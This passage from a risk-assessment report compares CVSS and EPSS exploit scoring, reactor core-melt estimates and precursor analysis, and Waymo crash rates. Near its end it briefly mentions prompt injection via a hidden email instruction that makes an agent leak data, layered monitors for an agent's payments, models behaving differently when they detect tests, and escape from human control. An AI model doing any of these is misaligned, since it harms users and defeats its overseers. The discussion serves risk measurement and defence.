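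Raw counts can mislead because Symantec may not look for attacks on old or rare software. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew random samples from each list 400 times, matching them to the exploited flaws on characteristics such as the kind of damage. In the sample from the national database, attackers had exploited 5 per cent of flaws scoring 6 or more and 1.4 per cent of the rest. Fixing every flaw that scored 6 or more would have covered 92 per cent of the exploited flaws, but also 76 per cent of the others. As a two-tier rubric, this cutoff has an AUC of only 0.58.

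They called the gap of about 3.5 percentage points negligible and compared it with the 43 per cent reduction in deaths from wearing a seat belt. This is too harsh, because the seat-belt figure is a relative reduction, while 3.5 points is the difference between two small percentages. In relative terms, the higher-scoring flaws were 3.6 times as likely to have been attacked. Matching the samples on damage probably also hid some of the score's predictive power, because damage is a large part of the score. The false alarms are a stronger reason to doubt CVSS as a guide to what to fix.

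The study also found that almost every flaw had an exploitability score between 8 and 10, whether or not anyone had exploited it, so that part of the formula barely helped to predict exploitation. Whether criminals were selling an attack was a better predictor. About 76 per cent of the flaws in the kits appeared in Symantec's data, compared with 4 per cent of those that had demonstration code but were not in a kit.

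### A score trained on attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. A group at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association of security specialists, oversees it. The third version, described by Jacobs and colleagues, is a machine-learning model with 1,477 inputs, including the flaw's age, its vendor, published attack code and mentions on Twitter. The inputs also include the CVSS answers, so those answers can still be useful when a model learns their weights from data.

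The model predicts whether the project's data partners will record any attempt to exploit a flaw, even if the attempt fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. The developers trained it on data through October 2022 and tested its predictions on attacks from 1 to 30 December. They judged each patching rule by its coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of attacked flaws that the rule selects for fixing, and efficiency is the share of selected flaws that attackers then try to exploit.

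Attackers tried to exploit almost 8,000 flaws that December. Two rules would have caught about 6,500 of them:

| Rule | Flaws to patch | Share of all published flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or above | About 110,000 | 58.1% | 82% | About 6% |
| EPSS 0.088 or above | About 14,000 | 7.3% | 82% | About 47% |

Defenders would patch about 17 flaws for every one that attackers tried to exploit under the CVSS rule, compared with about two under the EPSS rule. The CVSS rule still did better than chance, since patching the same share of flaws at random, 58 per cent, would catch only about 58 per cent of the exploited ones.

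Raising the CVSS cut-off doesn't solve the problem. In the sample in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019), the paper that introduced the system's first version, moving the cut-off from 8 to 10 raised efficiency only from 8.2 to 9.5 per cent, while coverage fell from 49 to 15 per cent.

EPSS also gives probabilities, so its developers could test calibration as well as ranking. The probabilities closely matched the observed frequencies. The model's Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, was 0.016, where 0 is perfect. Giving every flaw the same 4 per cent chance would have scored about 0.04, so EPSS clearly improved on that baseline, though by less than its near-zero score might suggest. CVSS scores can't be tested this way because they aren't probabilities.

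A model that tests well can become less accurate over time. *Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that now supports the model, reports that version 3 became slightly less accurate over two years. The company compared EPSS with CVSS again for version 4, using about 239,000 flaws. Patching every flaw rated CVSS 7 or above meant fixing 50.7 per cent of the flaws, with 74.6 per cent coverage and about 6 per cent efficiency. Using EPSS achieved similar coverage by fixing 6 per cent of the flaws, with 47 per cent efficiency.

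EPSS version 5 followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scores 0.633 on a ranking measure, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1. The announcement doesn't include new coverage or efficiency figures to compare with CVSS.

People who build EPSS ran these evaluations. Outsiders would struggle to repeat them because, as *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out, the forum doesn't share the underlying data or the model.

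### Attacks that no sensor records

All these coverage figures are shares of detected attacks. Most of the sensors behind EPSS look for known patterns, so they miss an attack if nobody has written a pattern for it. Jacobs and colleagues add that the sensors mainly watch public-facing networks and are less suited to detecting attacks on medical devices, cars and industrial equipment. The same sensors supply both the training and test data, so a model can get excellent test results while missing the attacks that the sensors miss. The record can also include too much, because the sensors can't distinguish researchers probing the internet from criminals.

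The best-known public list of exploited flaws is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). To be listed, a flaw must have a CVE identifier, an available remedy and some relevance to US government systems or critical infrastructure. Federal agencies must fix the listed flaws by a deadline. In December 2022, the catalogue covered only 5.9 per cent of the flaws that EPSS's data partners saw attackers trying to exploit. Part of that gap reflects the catalogue's narrower purpose, but part probably reflects a lack of information.

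The security company VulnCheck looks for attacks by putting deliberately vulnerable machines online. In November 2026 it did this in seven countries with OpenEMR, a medical records system. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws in 23 days. None of the eight flaws was in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck sells this kind of data, so it benefits from showing such gaps, but the attacks might have gone unrecorded without those machines.

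Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposed a way to estimate how much such catalogues miss. They take a flaw's EPSS score at the start of each 30-day period since its publication and combine the scores p₁ to pₙ as follows:

Probability of past exploitation = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The formula uses 30-day periods and reduces the last period's score in proportion if that period is shorter. One flaw in a WordPress plug-in never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but after 20 periods the formula gave a 70 per cent chance that somebody had observed an attack on it. The sum of these probabilities across many flaws is the expected number that have been exploited. For the 66,125 flaws published since March 2023, the total was 1,006, or 1.5 per cent. For all 273,979 flaws it was 39,925, or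 14.6 per cent, though this figure relies on older and less accurate scores. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws had 1,228 entries in December 2024. A fair estimate of what the catalogue missed would count only flaws within its scope.

Mell and Spring treat their figures as lower bounds because, they argue, one attack makes another more likely. But the formula could also greatly overestimate past exploitation. Suppose 100 flaws have identical EPSS inputs, and attackers use the same five every month and never the other 95. A calibrated model would give each flaw a 5 per cent chance of exploitation every month. After 20 months, the formula would give each a 64 per cent chance of having been exploited, which implies 64 exploited flaws when there are only five. Attacks do seem to persist on the same flaws. The 12,243 exploited flaws in Jacobs and colleagues' data averaged more than 500 days of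 recorded attempts each.

Mell and Spring acknowledge that dependence between the monthly scores could cause errors and that the margin of error is unknown. They asked companies for data to test the method. EPSS predicts observed attacks, so the formula can estimate what a catalogue has missed compared with the sensors, but better arithmetic couldn't make it estimate what the sensors have missed.

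### The surge of 2026

The number of recorded flaws (CVEs) has risen sharply as people use AI to look for them. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 in all of 2025. According to VulnCheck, the share exploited has held steady at about 1.4 per cent.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, calculated that share for the first half of 2026 by dividing the 495 flaws that VulnCheck newly listed as exploited, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in the same months. The share fell from the previous half-year because published flaws rose by 45 per cent and newly exploited flaws by only 10 per cent. It had been 2.7 per cent in late 2023. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears months or years after publication, so attacks on the new flaws may still come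 to light.

The number of disclosed vulnerabilities is also affected by a change in who can
issue CVE identifiers, as more organisations can now do so. This is partly why Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not divide the number of exploited vulnerabilities by the number disclosed. The trend in attacks is also uncertain. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google finding that exploitation grew by almost 100 per cent, whereas VulnCheck reported 10 per cent. Different periods and definitions may explain much of the gap.

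A surge like this can change how well a rubric performs even if the rubric stays the same. If the number of flaws scoring 7 or above doubles while the number of those exploited stays the same, patching everything at 7 or above becomes half as efficient. An AI risk tier could lose value as a warning in the same way if developers released many more harmless systems that met its criteria.

### Severity and likelihood

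Defenders of CVSS reply that all these tests measure the wrong thing. Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a comparison of the two systems, concedes that CVSS is clearly documented as a measure of technical severity, not of risk or exploitation. A flaw can be severe even if nobody ever attacks it.

This is a good defence of the score, but it does little to justify how people use it. Allodi and Massacci quote guidance in which the US government told organisations to use CVSS scores to help prioritise repairs. A score used that way has to help people choose the right repairs, however its documentation describes it. CVSS also includes an exploitability component, so it has never measured only damage.

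Neither Allodi and Massacci nor the EPSS developers tested severity directly by checking whether attacks on higher-scoring flaws cause more damage. EPSS doesn't estimate damage, and its coverage measure counts a flaw that lets attackers deface a website the same as one that lets them shut down a hospital. If a few attacks cause most of the harm, a rule with 82 per cent coverage could still miss them. The success of EPSS therefore shows that a model can predict frequent exploitation attempts, which is easier than predicting rare disasters.

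### Scores for AI vulnerabilities

Security specialists have begun to adapt these methods to AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI Vulnerabilities Scoring System (AIVSS) as an AI-specific counterpart to CVSS. There is no well-known test of AIVSS comparable to those of CVSS.

A small test may already be possible for ordinary software flaws in AI products. Garrity counted 28 such flaws among those newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026. If analysts scored these with AIVSS, along with a large sample of AI flaws with no recorded attacks, they could estimate an AUC of around 0.75 with a standard error of about 0.05. That would be precise enough to tell a useful ranking from guesswork, but not to compare two similar scoring systems. The analysts would have to score the flaws without knowing which ones attackers had used.

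Flaws in a model's behaviour would be harder to test. An attacker may be able to make an AI agent leak private data by hiding an instruction in an ordinary email, and a network sensor that looks for known attack code could easily miss it. Many such flaws may have no CVE identifier, so nobody could match attacks to a list of scored flaws. Before anyone could validate AIVSS for these flaws, AI companies would need to agree on what counts as one flaw, search their logs for attempts to exploit it, and share what they find. Models of the wider harm from AI-assisted hacking rely on estimates of even more quantities that nobody has yet measured.

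## Reactor accident estimates and the accident record

Software security firms can test their scores on thousands of attacks a month. Nuclear engineers in the early 1970s had to estimate the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, before one had ever happened in a commercial reactor of the usual American type. They did this by breaking the accident into smaller failures that happened often enough to count. Several core melts have happened since, so we can now check how good the estimate was.

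Earlier officials had relied on expert opinion to estimate the chance of a severe accident. In 1957 a US government study found that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, recounts that the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts, who put the chance at around one in a million for each year a reactor runs. The commission admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know the exact magnitude" of that chance.

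### Event trees and fault trees

By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had better tools. According to *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a history by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), these tools were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses but gave realistic odds only when analysts had enough data and imagination. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a team that spent three years and about $4 million applying them to reactors. The result was the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number.

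An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken parts that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities of failure. If any one failure is enough, the analyst adds the probabilities, which is accurate when they are small.

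Suppose a cooling pipe leaks once in 1,000 reactor-years (all numbers here are invented). The emergency injection system has two pumps, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing, and one shared valve with a 0.1 per cent chance of failing. Injection fails if both pumps fail (0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004) or the valve fails (0.001), so its total chance of failing is about 0.0014. If injection works, a separate long-term cooling system must take over, and it fails 0.3 per cent of the time.

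| After the leak | Outcome | Rate per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|
| Injection works, long-term cooling works | Safe | 996 |
| Injection works, long-term cooling fails | Core melt | 3.0 |
| Injection fails | Core melt | 1.4 |

The core-melt rate from this kind of leak is therefore 4.4 per million reactor-years, or about 1 in 230,000. Analysts can calculate this rate without having observed a core melt, because pumps and valves fail often enough for their failure rates to be measured.

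But multiplying the two pumps' probabilities is correct only if the pumps fail independently. A single cause, such as a bad batch of grease, can disable both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 10 per cent of pump failures are of this kind, the chance of losing both pumps rises from 0.04 to 0.23 per cent and the melt rate rises to 6.3 per million. The analyst can also leave out a branch altogether, and the calculation will not show that it is missing.

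WASH-1400 added up the probabilities of the accident paths at real plants and estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. It put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five in either direction. American reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could only rule out rates above about 1 in 67 reactor-years, so the evidence for a rate as low as the estimate came almost entirely from the report's event and fault trees.

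### The Lewis review

The NRC asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to check the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low. They were certain that its error bands were too narrow, but couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and weak treatment of common-cause failures, all of which could have made the estimate too low. It could also have been too high, because the study underestimated operators' ability to improvise and many of its inputs reflected regulators' habitual caution.

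In the *Nuclear Reactors* episode of *The MacNeil/Lehrer Report*, an interviewer asked Lewis whether the findings might be right even if there was no way to measure that. He answered, "That's exactly right." Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* did estimate the error. It judged that WASH-1400's average was most likely 12 times too high and could not be too low by as much as a factor of four. It also estimated that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

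Lewis and colleagues had more confidence in the trees as a way of ranking accident paths. WASH-1400 had found that small leaks, human errors and routine disturbances contributed heavily to the risk, and the reviewers complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not reflect this. In March 1979, six months after their report, a stuck valve and operator errors turned a routine disturbance at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania into a partial core melt. This was the kind of accident that the study's ranking had emphasized. If the 1-in-20,000 estimate had been right, the chance of such an accident in the 432 reactor-years that American plants ran from 1969 to 1979 would have been about 2 per cent. At the pessimistic end of the study's range, it would have been about 10 per cent. One accident can't settle which figure was closer.

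### Comparing the estimate with the record

The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so WASH-1400's rate implies about one core melt. Three power plant accidents have caused major core melts: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Three reactors melted at Fukushima, so the total is five if each reactor is counted separately.

| How Fukushima counts | Core melts | Rate per reactor-year | 95 per cent interval |
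|---|---|---|---|
| One accident | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300 |
| Three accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 1,700 |

Whether Fukushima counts as one event or three matters a great deal for a statistical test. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least three melts would be about 8 per cent, which most statisticians would not treat as grounds for rejecting the estimate. The chance of at least five would be only 0.4 per cent, but that calculation treats the Fukushima melts as independent, when one tsunami knocked out the power that all three reactors needed for cooling. Counting Fukushima as one event is therefore better for testing the estimate, though counting all three melts is better for someone who wants to know how many reactors melt.

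WASH-1400 covered only water-cooled American designs, so Chernobyl arguably doesn't belong in the comparison. Excluding it and the roughly one-quarter of reactor-years from other designs barely changes the rates. Adding two small partial melts at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980, raises the larger count to seven, or 1 in 2,900 reactor-years.

By any of these counts, core melts have been roughly three to seven times as frequent as WASH-1400's central estimate. That is respectable for an estimate made with no accidents to work from, though the range is almost as wide as the estimate's critics feared. The accident record is also consistent with the Lewis review, which doubted WASH-1400's conclusion that earthquakes and fires added almost nothing to the risk. A fire had disabled much of the safety equipment at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975, and an earthquake and its tsunami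 caused the Fukushima accident.

The comparison is much less informative about a new plant. Designers of modern reactors commonly estimate a core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 a year. The accident record is enough to reject that figure as an average for the past world fleet, because at that rate the chance of three or more accidents would be only about 0.1 per cent. But the old fleet had different equipment, and owners changed it after every accident. Supporting the modern figure from experience alone would take 300,000 reactor-years without core damage, or about 700 years with some 440 reactors running. Until then, the case for new plants depends on fault and event trees, and on evidence about the failures that precede a meltdown.

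### Precursors

Lewis and colleagues had recommended applying the trees to real mishaps as they occurred, and the NRC began its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979. A precursor is a partial failure on a known path to an accident. For each one, the analyst treats what happened as certain and uses an event tree to estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, which gives a conditional probability of core damage.

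The *Proposed Minutes for the ACRS Subcommittee Meeting on Reliability and Probabilistic Assessment* (1983), from a panel that advises the NRC, describe one example. After an ice storm in February 1973, operators at Maine Yankee were testing valves that supply emergency water to the high-pressure pumps. Ice kept one valve shut and stopped another from opening fully. No pipe was leaking, so no accident followed, but the plant had temporarily lost much of its protection against a leak.

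The programme's record lists a duration of 360 hours. If small leaks happen once every 100 reactor-years (an assumed figure), the chance of one in that time is about 1 in 2,400. The programme also rated the chance that a crew would fail to repair a fault in time as 0.1 if they could easily fix it from the control room, 0.5 if someone had to go to the equipment, and 1 if they could not fix it quickly. With a rating of 0.5, the conditional probability of core damage would be about 1 in 4,900.

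Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 reports that plants filed from 1969 to 1979. They selected 529 for detailed review, classed 169 as precursors and called 52 significant because their conditional probabilities of severe core damage were at least 1 in 1,000. Three Mile Island ranked highest, with a probability of 1, because its core was damaged.

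They added the conditional probabilities and divided by 432 reactor-years, which gave an estimate of 1.7 to 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. Even the lower figure was 34 times WASH-1400's core-melt rate, although severe core damage is a somewhat broader category.

### The dispute over the summed rate

The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations replied that the rate was 30 times too high. *Interim Research Information Letter 136*, an NRC memorandum (Minogue, 1983), summarises its case. The institute said that some of the chosen failures were irrelevant, that the generic trees did not match real equipment, and that the study underestimated how well operators would cope. It lowered some of the repair ratings from 1 to 0.5, 0.1 or 0.01, which can cut an event's probability a hundredfold.

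Some of those criticisms were reasonable, but the figure of 30 was not a fair correction. The institute lowered the rate by adding reactor running time into 1982 without looking for precursors after 1979. It also included the expected benefit of repairs made after the accidents. The *ACRS Report on the Accident Sequence Precursor Study* (1983), from the same advisory panel, pointed out that the study had tried to estimate the risk in the 1970s. Dividing 4.5 per 1,000 by 30 implies 0.06 accidents in 432 reactor-years, but there had been one.

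A member of the NRC's staff objected, more convincingly, that giving Three Mile Island a weight of 1 biased the total upward. Suppose a certain kind of precursor leads to core damage with probability p. Counting p every time it occurs gives the right total on average. Counting 1 when it leads to core damage and p otherwise gives an average of p × 1 + (1 − p) × p, which is nearly 2p when p is small. Three Mile Island did make up about half of the study's estimate. Minarick and Kukielka also accepted that other overcounting might have made the rate up to three times too high.

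The team also undercounted precursors. When they reread a random tenth of the reports, they found four precursors they had missed, and estimated that they had caught 83 per cent of the total. A 1977 mishap at Davis-Besse in Ohio closely resembled the later accident at Three Mile Island, but it got a low probability because the plant's report left out an important detail about the emergency pumps, an omission that rereading the reports could not have corrected.

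Minogue compared the precursor rate, by then revised to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years, with the average of about 0.3 per 1,000 from risk models of individual plants. He judged the two "not inconsistent", but only after excluding Three Mile Island, Browns Ferry and a third serious event at Rancho Seco in California, on the assumption that repairs had dealt with their causes. This test was lenient because any model will agree better with experience after the three worst events are removed, and whether the repairs had worked was part of what needed checking.

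Minogue also explained that the total was the programme's least reliable number, because analysts observe the first failures on an accident path but have to calculate the later ones, and the uncertainty grows with each branch. The estimate for one backup water system was based on only eight failures. He trusted the programme more for identifying which accident paths deserved attention and for finding paths that the plant models had missed.

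Later results also show the difficulty, because they can vary greatly from year to year. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) gives the number of precursors in each probability band. If every event in 1996 had the highest probability in its band, the total would be about 0.012, or roughly 1.2 per 10,000 reactor-years with 100 reactors running. The same calculation for 1997 gives a rate about 50 times lower. One event accounts for most of the difference, so a single year's total depends mainly on whether one serious precursor occurred.

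There were only three precursors above 1 in 1,000 from 1987 to 1997, compared with 52 from 1969 to 1979, even though the later period had more than twice as many reactor-years. Safety very probably improved, but Sattison warns against reading overall trends from the reports because the selection rules and models kept changing. A check that uses only rankings is less vulnerable to those changes. Plant models generally rated boiling-water reactors as less likely to suffer core damage than pressurised-water ones, and the NRC (1998) noted that boiling-water reactors had no precursors in 1997. The agency found the split between the two types consistent with the models.

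### When near misses are informative

Precursors help estimate accident risk when they share causes with the accident. Iced valves matter because the plant would need those valves in a real leak. To turn a near miss into a probability, the analyst must also know which barriers remain and how often each one fails. The log must be close to complete. Sattison credits the programme's data to a legal duty to report, inspectors stationed at every plant and severe penalties for concealment.

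Reducing minor accidents doesn't necessarily reduce major ones in proportion, because the two can have different causes. In 1931 the American safety engineer Herbert Heinrich proposed that each major injury at work comes with about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. People often draw these numbers as a pyramid and take them to mean that major accidents will fall in proportion to minor ones. BP's injury rates were improving before an explosion killed 15 people at its Texas City refinery in 2005. An independent panel later found that the company had mistaken those rates for evidence that its refinery processes were safe.

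A fixed ratio also gives every near miss the same weight, so a trivial fault counts as much as one that nearly damaged a core. The reactor precursors of 1985 ranged from one with a conditional probability above 1 in 100 to three below 1 in a billion. If staff began reporting twice as many trivial faults, Heinrich's ratio would predict twice as many disasters.

### Borrowing strength from similar plants

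Each branch of a tree needs a failure rate, but a single plant may have had no failures to estimate it from. Treating the plant's rate as zero is wrong, and using the fleet average ignores differences between plants. The advisory panel complained in 1983 that there was no universally accepted way to combine a plant's own record with the fleet average. Hierarchical Bayesian models now offer a way to do this, called partial pooling.

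If 20 plants each run for ten years and have 40 pump failures between them, the average is 2 failures per plant, or 0.2 a year. If every plant had the same underlying rate, the variance of the counts would also be about 2, because a Poisson count's variance equals its mean. If the observed variance is 3, the extra 1 reflects real differences between plants. Dividing that 1 by 10², because the counts cover ten years, gives a variance of 0.01 between the plants' yearly rates, or a standard deviation of 0.1.

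A Gamma distribution with that mean and spread has a shape of 4 and is equivalent to having already observed 4 failures in 20 years. The estimated failure rate for a plant with k failures in ten years is then (4 + k)/(20 + 10) per year. The table shows how this estimate changes if the plants vary less or more.

| Standard deviation between plants | Estimate for a plant with no failures | Estimate for a plant with six failures |
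|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (nearly identical) | 0.20 a year | 0.21 a year |
| 0.10 | 0.13 a year | 0.33 a year |
| 0.40 (very different) | 0.02 a year | 0.56 a year |

The more alike the plants are, the more weight the fleet's record gets. A full hierarchical model would also account for uncertainty about the spread between plants, which can be estimated only roughly with data from 20 plants. The method works well for pumps because some plants in the fleet have had failures. If none has, as with most kinds of catastrophe, there is no spread to measure and no failure data from other plants to use. Pooling plants that differ in an important respect, such as whether they have an adequate sea wall, can also produce misleading estimates.

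### Accident costs and the INES scale

A core-melt rate counts Three Mile Island and Chernobyl equally, though the first released little radiation and the second contaminated much of Europe. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette studied the cost of nuclear accidents. They found that accidents costing more than $20 million had become less frequent, at about 3 per 1,000 reactor-years, and that the typical accident cost less after Three Mile Island. But the cost distribution had an extremely heavy tail, with an index of 0.5 to 0.6. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined.

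As with wars and epidemics, a tail index this low means that the average cost can't be estimated from the record. The title's "dragon kings" are events even larger than the rest of the heavy tail would suggest, perhaps because an accident runs out of control once it passes a certain point. Leaving aside improvements made since Fukushima, the paper's models gave a 50 per cent chance of another accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 60 to 150 years. The width of that range suggests how little can be learned from two huge accidents.

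They also criticised the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), the official severity scale, which runs from 0 to 7. Each level is meant to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, but level 7 has no upper limit. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactivity. In a 2015 preprint, the three researchers calculated that Fukushima would need a rating of about 11 for the scale to match its cost.

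The International Atomic Energy Agency says INES is meant for telling the public quickly how serious an event is, not for comparing safety between countries. Its levels also reflect radiation and damaged safeguards, so a mismatch with cost doesn't prove that the levels are wrong. Much of Fukushima's cost came from evacuation and clean-up, which depend on government decisions and on how many people live nearby. These are good objections to the demand for a level 11, but they don't help an analyst estimate expected harm from the ratings, because the top level groups together the events that account for most of that harm.

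### Trees for AI systems

Anyone applying these methods to AI must first draw the tree. Jackson and colleagues observe that classical analysis assumes engineers can identify most of the ways a system can fail in advance, whereas a language model works in open-ended settings, has opaque decision logic and can fail in ways that hide its errors. Touzet and colleagues trace the problem to training, which fits billions of numbers to data and leaves developers without a complete blueprint from which to work out what each part does.

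Both research teams still think the methods are worth adapting. Jackson and colleagues describe a version that guides assessors along paths from a system's characteristics to harms in society. It produces risk bands with written assumptions instead of precise probabilities. Others use Bayesian networks, which can represent steps that depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues add that industries such as nuclear power require firm guarantees against some failures, in addition to probability estimates. Developers can't yet offer such guarantees for large AI models.

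Precursor analysis could work sooner for narrow, well-understood paths. Suppose a company's AI agent can make payments, and a permission check, an automated monitor and a human reviewer are meant to stop unauthorised ones. In a year, the company logs 40 attempts that got past the permission check. If staged tests suggest that the monitor misses 5 per cent of such attempts and the reviewer misses 20 per cent, the expected number of unauthorised payments is 40 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.4. If the reviewer approves whatever the monitor passes, the expected number is 2. The company could find out which figure is closer by testing the two safeguards together.

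Even here, the failure rates would be less dependable than those of pumps. A model might behave differently when it detects a test, which a pump can't do, and an attacker can keep trying until something works. For a wider danger, such as a model escaping human control, nobody has an agreed list of the remaining barriers or a record of how often each one fails. An analyst could still draw an event tree, but would have to guess the probability at nearly every branch.

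## Driverless cars: crash rates by severity

Driverless taxis have better exposure data than almost any other AI system, because one large operator publishes how far its cars drive. American agencies have counted crashes and miles for human drivers for decades. An assessor can therefore compare the crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers at each level of severity, from minor injuries to deaths, and see which levels have enough data to support a conclusion.

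### How many miles a claim needs

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, with miles in place of system-years, a fleet would have to drive about 3/0.0000000109, or 275 million, miles without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. If there were one death, the fleet would have to drive about 435 million miles.

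Proving a modest improvement takes much longer. Over 5 billion miles, a fleet with the human fatality rate would have about 54 deaths, and a fleet that was 20 per cent safer would have about 43. That difference is just large enough to be statistically significant, but about half the time the safer fleet would have more than 43 deaths by chance, and the difference would not be significant. Kalra and Paddock found that an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement requires 11 billion miles. Detecting a 5 per cent improvement requires 215 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars nearly 10,000 years.

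| Claim to be shown with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most the human rate, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 per cent below the human rate (80 per cent chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

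*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that such calculations use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection matters most for large improvements. If a fleet's death rate were 80 per cent below the human one, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require about 180 million miles, which can't be right because 275 million are needed even if there are no deaths. An exact Poisson calculation gives about 580 million miles for an 87 per cent chance of success. That is a twentieth of the distance needed to prove a 20 per cent improvement, so a very safe fleet could be proved safer much sooner than the most quoted figures suggest.

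### Waymo's record at each level

By 2015, test cars from Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, too few to compare injury rates. In *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues analyzed 7.1 million miles driven without a human driver. They found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.80 for human drivers, or about three crashes where 20 would have been expected at the human rate. A later peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and included serious injuries.

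Waymo's newest figures run to June 2026 and cover 271.3 million miles. The company publishes percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together give the counts below. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human rate as exactly known.

| Severity | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
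| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Death alone | Not published | Not published | – | – |

The difference from human drivers is well established for the first two levels, and also established for serious injury, though from only three crashes. Waymo relies on police reports to confirm that an injury was serious, and leaves a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three more cases were confirmed as serious, the count would double, but the reduction would still be about 90 per cent.

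The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently reached a similar result. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) set 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 against 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Waymo had 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police, compared with about 203 expected at the human rate. That is 68 per cent lower, with an interval of 60 to 75 per cent. The rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower.

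None of those 64 crashes was fatal, but this is very weak evidence that Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Human drivers in the study were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving Waymo's distance would be expected to have 1.1 fatal crashes and would have a one-in-three chance of having none.

Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to test deaths separately. At the institute's human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes in the top category, so it had at most three confirmed fatal crashes, but the published table doesn't show how many of the three were fatal. A fleet with the human rate would have three or fewer fatal crashes 15 per cent of the time, and one or none less than 2 per cent of the time. In June, Waymo (2026) had reported 220 million miles up to March,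 so the fleet was adding about 50 million a quarter. At that pace it would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027.

### Human crashes that nobody reports

The human figures come from police records. Waymo uses a federal estimate that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so it divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. This raises the expected number of injury crashes from about 696 to 1,024.

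| Share of human injury crashes assumed unreported | Expected injury crashes | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 696 | 74% |
| 25% (an older federal estimate) | 928 | 80% |
| 32% (the estimate Waymo uses) | 1,024 | 82% |
| 50% | 1,393 | 87% |

The difference is so large that no plausible correction to the human crash rate changes the conclusion. For a fleet only slightly better than human drivers, the correction would determine the result. A fleet with 10 per cent fewer injury crashes than the corrected human rate would appear to have 32 per cent more than the uncorrected rate.

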